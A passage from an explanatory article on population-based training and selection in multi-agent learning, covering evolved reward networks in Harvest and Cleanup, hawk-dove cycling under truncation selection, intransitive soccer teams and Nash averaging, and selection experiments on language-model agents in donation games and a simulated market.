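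The final shared networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two v values ended close to zero, leaving a simple rule that other players' success is rewarding. In Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues think Harvest needed a more complicated reward to keep others from taking too many apples.

A made-up example shows how two opposite signs can do this. Let x be the other players' recent points, and let the bonus be

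x − 2 × max(0, x − 10).

The bonus rises with the others' success up to 10 points, then falls, and becomes a penalty above 20. This reward favors outcomes in which the others eat but do not strip the field, which a single positive weight on their success could not do.

The w values were positive but otherwise seemed arbitrary. The system drew co-players at random, so another player's position in the list carried no useful information, and there was little selection pressure to weight positions differently.

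These agents knew exactly how many points every other player had earned, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Wang and colleagues propose testing noisier signals, or signals that agents could fake. The result for assortative matching also depends on reliable information, because the system tracked what every agent did.

### Was tagging worth it?

In Harvest, agents tagged each other more often when each had its own reward network than when they shared one that looked back at recent points. They also tagged more often with the forward-looking networks. The heavy penalty for being tagged helps explain why these versions did worse in Harvest. Tagging was much rarer overall in Cleanup.

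By Schaffer's condition, tagging would be barely worthwhile as spite in a population of 50. The tagger loses 1 point and the tagged agent loses 50, which lowers the average of the other 49 agents by 50/49, or about 1.02 points. The tagger therefore gains 0.02 points relative to that average, while the five players together lose 51.

Ten tags in one game would give the tagger a relative gain of 0.2 points. The group would lose 510 points, more than the 400 that five greedy harvesters collect in a whole game. With 51 agents in the population, the relative gain would be zero, and with 52 it would be a loss. Wang and colleagues do not include this calculation in their paper, and they do not report spite.

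An advantage of 0.02 points per tag is far too small to explain the extra tagging by itself. Ordinary self-interest is a more plausible explanation. If being tagged teaches others to keep away, the tagger gets more apples, and a few apples are worth far more than the relative gain. Agents may also have punished those that took too much, which is what tagging was intended for.

Changing the population size would help separate these explanations, because self-interest and punishment work the same way at any size. With 20 agents, a tag would take 50/19, or 2.6 points, from the average of the others, and with 200 it would take 0.25. If spite mattered, agents should tag more in the smaller population. But smaller populations also search less well, so the test should include a version in which the tagger loses more than 2.6 points per tag, so that spite gives no advantage at either size.

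When a reward network is scored on the group's total, each tag lowers that score by 51 points. Tagging can therefore survive only if it prevents a larger loss, for example by stopping a player from destroying a patch of apples.

### Donation games with language models

Selection in a social dilemma does not require reinforcement learning. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment with language models whose strategies were short written texts. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, never with the same partner twice. In each pair, a donor decided how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor saw some information about how the recipient had treated others.

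After each game, the richer half survived. Six new agents replaced the rest and wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continued for ten generations. Everyone would become richer if everyone gave, but ranking increased the disadvantage to each giver. A donor who gives 1 unit raises the average of the other 11 agents by 2/11 of a unit, and so loses about 1.18 units relative to that average. Giving can survive this kind of selection only if others reward it, for instance by refusing to give to agents that have been selfish.

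Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate rules for punishing selfish players, some of which depended on how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. GPT-4o agents became more distrustful over the generations. When Vallinder and Hughes added an option to pay to punish others, only the Claude agents earned more. Results also varied between runs of the same model. These models are now long out of date, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. But the experiment shows that the same selection rule can lead to cooperation or distrust depending on the agents it acts on.

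It does not show that selection caused the changes. New agents wrote new strategies in every generation, and a model may tend to make strategies more generous or more suspicious when it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and control for it in their own experiment.

They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. In the control, nobody earned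 or lost money, and the system replaced two random agents per round with altered copies of other random agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge of 1 per token (a piece of text) the model writes | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Control without selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

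The market charged for tokens but did not penalise mistakes. Accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, and the correlation between the two traits was 0.82. Caged hens are harmed by the same mechanism, in which selecting on one trait also changes another that is correlated with it. However, agents in this market could not take money from each other, so the experiment does not test harmful competition.

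Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points under the fine (first row), but it also rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, so rewriting alone may account for about half of the increase. With ten runs per condition, the rise in the control was not statistically significant. The collapse under the token charge is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the upward trend in the control. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single data point, since agents in the same run are related.

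The donation game could use the same control. If six random agents survived each generation instead of the richest six, any growth in generosity would have to come from how the model rewrites strategies or from chance.

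## How the copying rule itself goes wrong

A copying rule can fail even when fitness measures exactly what the designer wants. It can make a population swing between two kinds of agent that ought to coexist, or overwrite an agent with a copy of an opponent it usually beats. It can also discard the agents that would have become the best. Each of these failures affects evolved reward weights differently.

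### Overshooting a stable mixture

In the hawk-dove game, fighting is most rewarding when few others fight. The payoffs here are the same as before, with 4 for a hawk that meets a dove, 0 for that dove and 2 for each of two doves, except that two hawks now lose 2 each. If a share p of a large population plays hawk, a hawk averages 4 − 6p and a dove 2 − 2p. The averages are equal when half the population plays hawk, and hawks do better than doves below that share and worse above it.

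If each type grows in proportion to its fitness, the population moves gradually towards an even split. *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005) points out that this standard model of evolution can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. It also shows that truncation selection can miss stable mixtures, because it selects by rank and ignores how small a lead is.

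Suppose that 40 of 100 agents are hawks and that the top half reproduces. Hawks average 1.6 and doves 1.2. If the scores contain no luck, every hawk ranks above every dove, and the population goes round a cycle:

| Hawks now | Type that ranks higher | Agents in the top half | Hawks next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hawks | 40 hawks, 10 doves | 80% |
| 80% | Doves | 20 doves, 30 hawks | 60% |
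| 60% | Doves | 40 doves, 10 hawks | 20% |
| 20% | Hawks | 20 hawks, 30 doves | 40% |

The average payoff over this cycle is 0.8, compared with 1.0 at the even split. PBT's usual rule, in which the bottom 20% copy the top 20%, produces smaller swings. 20 doves copy hawks in the first round and 20 hawks copy doves in the next, so the share of hawks alternates between 40% and 60%.

The gentler rule can still eliminate a type that is useful only in small numbers. If two hawks each lost 18 when they met, the stable share of hawks would be 10%. When hawks reach 12%, they all rank in the bottom 20% and all copy doves. A lone hawk would then earn 4 against the doves' 2, but no hawks remain to be copied.

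Noise in the scores dampens the swings, because some doves then outrank some hawks by luck. In the game with the even split, if luck gives each agent's average score a standard deviation of 1 point, the share of hawks under PBT's rule goes from 40% to 45%, then 48%, then 49%. The swings persist only if the standard deviation is below about 0.28, so more accurate scores can make the problem worse. If the score from a single game has a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging over 100 games reduces it to 0.3, which is just enough noise to stop the swings. Averaging over 1,000 games reduces it to less than 0.1, and the swings continue.

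Staggered updates also help, as long as the scores are recent. Suppose 12 of 30 agents are hawks and agents copy one at a time. After three copies there are 15 hawks, and they no longer outscore the doves. But if each score reflects the population as it was six copies earlier, doves keep copying hawks until there are 21, and the number of hawks then swings between 9 and 21, or 30% and 70%. Slow ratings like those in the soccer run can cause such a lag.

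*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses PBT as a continuous process in a very large population. In an experiment with 500 agents, measuring scores over a longer period reduced noise and sped up convergence. But its equations assume that a setting's fitness doesn't depend on how common the setting is. When fitness does depend on this, as with hawks and doves, measuring over a longer period also makes the score more outdated.

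In a run with evolved rewards, the hawks might be agents with a large weight on tagging. The population's average tagging weight would then rise and fall, and its final value would depend on when the run stopped. These swings would appear in a log of every exploit step but could be missing from a log of every second one, because a hawk share that alternates between 40% and 60% would look constant.

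One remedy is to replace fewer agents per round, since replacing 5% limits each swing to 5 percentage points. Another is to let agents copy only when the payoffs differ by at least 0.5, which stops copying whenever hawks make up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the population. The mixture then survives, though not necessarily at the best proportions. Both remedies are based on this arithmetic rather than on experiments with learning agents.

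### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Liu and colleagues found a circle of this kind among their soccer teams. They needed test opponents, so they took ten teams from earlier training runs, each with 25 billion frames of experience, and had them play a million matches. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

Elo ratings could not represent this. B ranked first with 1,084 points, C second with 1,069, and A only fifth with 1,016. The 68-point gap between B and A implies that B should win about 60% of their matches (the paper gives 62%), but B won only 40.3%.

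These percentages count draws for the first team of each pair, so they exaggerate the circle. Liu and colleagues also analysed goal differences with Nash averaging, which treats the choice of team as a game in which two players each pick a team at random, with probabilities they choose. The solution is a mix of teams that no other choice can beat on average. A team that beat all the others would get all the weight in this mix, but here A, B and C shared it.

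This can change a ranking substantially. In a simplified calculation that treats the three percentages as win rates without draws, the unbeatable mix is 46% A, 33% B and 21% C. The largest weight goes to A, which was ranked fifth by Elo.

If A and B were single agents in the soccer population, A would have an expected win rate of 40% against B. That is below the copying threshold of 47%, so A would lose its network and copy B, even though A usually drew with or beat B. With a threshold of 70%, as in Capture the Flag, B's predicted lead would be too small to trigger a copy.

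PBT can make the distortion worse. Liu and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock gains a high Elo rating if the tournament contains many scissors players. Copying creates such groups of similar agents. A reward table that works well against the most common style can spread for that reason alone, then lose ground as the agents with that style disappear. Its weights rise and fall while the population gets no stronger. Nash averaging avoids this bias because adding copies of a team does not change the result.

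Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to evaluate agents, not to decide which ones to copy, but it did affect their conclusions. In a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, agents with a separate discount factor for each reward had the highest Elo rating. Against the test opponents A, B and C, however, those agents eventually did worse than a version with a single discount factor. Liu and colleagues concluded that their training population was less diverse than these opponents.

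A simpler safeguard for the copying rule is to play direct matches before each copy. After 100 matches, the uncertainty in a win rate is about 5 percentage points, so it is easy to detect when a team expected to win 60% of its matches wins only 40%. These matches take little compute compared with a burn-in of 1,000 games. They prevent a team from copying a direct opponent that is weaker than itself, but copying can still go in a circle, since A can copy C, C can copy B and B can copy A.

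### Does selection favour risk?

If only the winner of a contest reproduces, a gambler who usually fails may leave more descendants than a steady competitor. In 1999, Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer examined how far winner-take-all contests lead to the survival of risk-takers. Truncation selection raises the same concern, because it rewards agents for reaching the top of a ranking.

Suppose every agent's scores follow a bell curve with the same average and spread, except for one erratic agent whose spread is twice as large. An ordinary agent has to score 0.84 standard deviations above the average to reach the top 20%. The erratic agent needs only 0.42 of its own, larger standard deviations, so it gets there about 34% of the time. If the next generation came entirely from the top 20%, the erratic agent would leave about 1.7 times as many descendants as an ordinary one.

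PBT also replaces the networks of the bottom 20%, and the erratic agent is in that group about 34% of the time, as often as it is in the top 20%. Each top agent gains one copy on average, so the erratic agent's expected gain and loss cancel. Its lineage is more likely to grow or die out quickly, but selection does not favour it.

This balance disappears if too few agents serve as parents. Suppose the bottom six of 30 agents all copy the single best one, much as the main text of the Doom paper describes. The erratic agent comes first about 16% of the time, compared with 3% for an ordinary agent, so it gains an average of 0.97 copies per round but has only a 34% chance of losing its network.

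Designers make the same kind of one-sided choice at the end of every run, when they keep the agent with the highest score. They can correct for it by having the leading agents play new games and choosing based only on those results.

The balance also assumes that luck affects only the score. If luck affects what an agent learns, a copy inherits the lucky result. For example, two reward tables might produce the same average skill after a period of training, but with a standard deviation of 1 for the common table and 2 for the rare, more erratic one. After one exploit step, the erratic table's share of the population is unchanged on average. But its worst learners have disappeared and its best ones have doubled in number, so its agents' average skill is 1.46 points higher than it would have been without selection, compared with a gain of 0.56 for the steadier table. Agents with the erratic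 table therefore start the next round ahead on average, and the table begins to spread.

Copying can exploit luck in learning even when nothing else differs between agents. In one experiment, *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* gave 32 agents the same fixed settings, so they could copy only each other's networks. On two of the simulated-body control tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, agents that copied each other did better than the best of 32 agents that trained separately.

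This helps someone who wants a strong agent but misleads someone who wants to know which rewards are good. An erratic reward table can take over a population even though a typical learner would do no better with it. Training several fresh agents on the table would reveal this, because their results would vary widely and their average would be poor.

### Settings that pay off at once

The exploit step compares current scores, so it favours settings that bring quick improvements. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate lets a network keep making large changes, but those changes keep its performance unsettled. Lowering the rate usually raises the score immediately but slows later progress. Agents that lower it early therefore outscore the others, and the others copy them and lower it again.

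In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) tested PBT with 50 networks on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. PBT lowered the learning rate from the beginning. New networks trained on its schedules classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divided the population into groups. One group used accuracy as fitness, as usual. The others used how quickly their networks improved after switching to the next group's settings, with a separate set of workers measuring this improvement. This raised accuracy to 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. But the method was complicated, and the researchers did not publish their own code for it. Each ImageNet experiment also took about 200 core-days on Google's TPU chips.

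*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* replaced the prediction with a longer wait. It divided 32 agents into four groups of eight, which went through an exploit step every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. An agent that copied one from a slower group took both its network and its settings, but an agent that copied one from a faster group took only the network and used the settings of the best agent in its own group. This kept settings that had won through quick gains from spreading into the slow groups.

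The next table compares this method with random search, where settings never change, and with PBT using an exploit step every million steps. Each figure is the average of the middle half of seven runs.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
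| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT matched or beat random search on four tasks after 50 million steps, but was behind on four after a billion. On Walker2D, it improved by only about 1% in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. A designer who stopped early would have seen no sign of this problem. One way to detect it is to include a few agents that never copy others. If they overtake the rest of the population, the copying rule is doing harm.

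Much of the benefit came from copying less often. Most of the single populations that waited 10, 25 or 50 million steps between copies also beat random search in the end. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, so the main advantage of using several groups is that the designer doesn't have to know the best interval beforehand. Results were worse when slow groups also copied the settings of fast ones.

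More sophisticated ways of choosing new settings do not solve the problem. Some PBT variants replace random changes with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to predict which settings will do well. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five variants and found that the Bayesian ones tended to favour quick gains more than the others. This helped on tasks where quick gains led to good final results and hurt on other tasks. None of the five was best on both kinds of task.

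### Restarts and copying thresholds

Another recent method, from *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025), lengthens the interval between exploit steps during a run. The interval starts at 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, the method restarts the population and doubles the interval. About half the networks restart from random weights. The others restart from their old weights, shrunk to a fifth and with random noise added, so they keep a weak trace of what they had learned.

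The experiments used populations of eight on four image-recognition tasks and four simulated-robot tasks, with eight runs of each task. The new method did significantly better overall than ordinary PBT and three of its variants, even though those older methods could try four intervals and keep the best for each task. A fourth variant, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher than the new method when using its best interval, but the difference was not significant. Keeping the interval constant across restarts made the new method much worse, so the restarts alone do not explain its success.

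Resetting half the networks could also limit the hitchhiking of reward weights, because it would test those weights on networks that have not inherited any skill.

A third approach copies only when the difference is large. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) used PBT to train language models on tasks with automatically checkable answers. A model in the bottom quarter copied another only if its score was far below the best one. If the gap was moderate, the model kept its network and changed only its settings. Xu and colleagues introduced these thresholds because their scores were noisy and frequent copying reduces diversity. They also compared models after equal amounts of running time, since comparing the latest versions would favour whichever had trained longest.

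An experiment on a set of logic puzzles compared populations of eight with eight separate training runs. The figures are test accuracy over the last fifth of training, and "best" is the model that did best on a separate validation set.

| Method | Well-tuned start, average | Well-tuned start, best | Poor start, average | Poor start, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
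| Copying without random changes | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying with random changes | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With well-tuned settings, the whole method improved the best model on this task by only 0.1 percentage points. With poor settings, the separate runs deteriorated and copying prevented most of the damage. In the well-tuned run, the learning rate rose before it fell, so the population did not cut it early as it had on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues did not compare their thresholds with ordinary truncation, so it is unknown how much the thresholds contributed.

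### What short-sighted copying does to rewards

A reward for an easy skill acts much like an early cut in the learning rate. In soccer, a large reward for running at the ball soon produces agents that reach it first, while a large penalty for conceding may help only after agents have learned to defend. Frequent comparisons between agents would favour the running reward and shrink the conceding penalty, even if the penalty eventually led to stronger teams. The soccer agents' conceding penalty did fall early and recover late, which fits this account as well as it fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that the agents learned to score first.

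A weight that shrinks too far may not recover in time. After falling to a tenth of its value, it needs about 13 increases of 20% to return to where it started. A minimum value would keep the weight large enough to recover, and a slow group of agents would give it time to prove useful.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments support these remedies only indirectly. Their populations evolved training settings such as learning rates. The restart experiments also let the overall scale of the rewards change, but none of the three methods changed what the agents were rewarded for. The agents also did not compete against each other, so the experiments could not test whether a delayed benefit disappears when opponents change in the meantime.

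Repeating a successful schedule does not always reproduce its result. In the restart experiments, new image classifiers trained on the evolved schedules did as well as the originals, with 73.4% accuracy against 73.0% on one task. On the Humanoid task, the average score fell from 9,272 to 6,939, and the replays varied widely. Part of the original success came from copying agents that had learned well by chance. A replay of evolved reward weights could therefore score lower than the original run even if the weights were good.

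### When every agent has the same ancestor

Frequent copying also removes variety, even when no agent is better than another. If 30 equally good agents use truncation at 20%, all of them will descend from a single starting agent after roughly 100 rounds. With eight agents and two copies per round, this takes about 20 rounds. Real differences in skill make it faster. Once the agents all share one ancestor, their reward weights all trace back to one starting table, and only the small changes made in the explore step can add variety.

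Jaderberg and colleagues warned in 2017 that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck in this way. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* shows that lost variety can do harm by itself. In one experiment, every agent had the same fixed settings, so the settings could not explain differences in performance. On some tasks, agents that copied each other's networks still did worse than agents that trained separately. Using several copying intervals improved results here too.

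The simplest way to detect the problem is to count how many starting agents still have descendants. A count of one is normal late in a long run, but if it occurs in the first few rounds, the copying rule has selected a reward table before most alternatives had a fair test.

Some systems reward variety directly. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applies PBT to simulated worlds in which a dominant pattern tends to crowd out everything else. It scores each world by how much its behaviour differs from past behaviour and from the other worlds in the population. This suits a search for new behaviour. In a competitive game, it could spread a reward table that makes agents unusual without making them better, so a designer would have to score results as well as variety.

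More diversity also has drawbacks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PBT with two evolutionary methods on ten series of changing tasks. More diverse populations learned each task better (correlation 0.41) but forgot more of it (0.25). This pattern came from one of the evolutionary methods, a genetic algorithm, so it does not show that PBT would learn better with a more diverse population.

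Saved copies can preserve variety without keeping weak agents in training. In Xu and colleagues' system, a model that has fallen far behind can copy an earlier saved version if that version scored at least as well as the current best. A designer could save reward tables in the same way and bring back one that had disappeared from the population. In a competitive game, a saved agent would have to play the current population before another agent copied it, because it earned its old score against opponents that have since changed.
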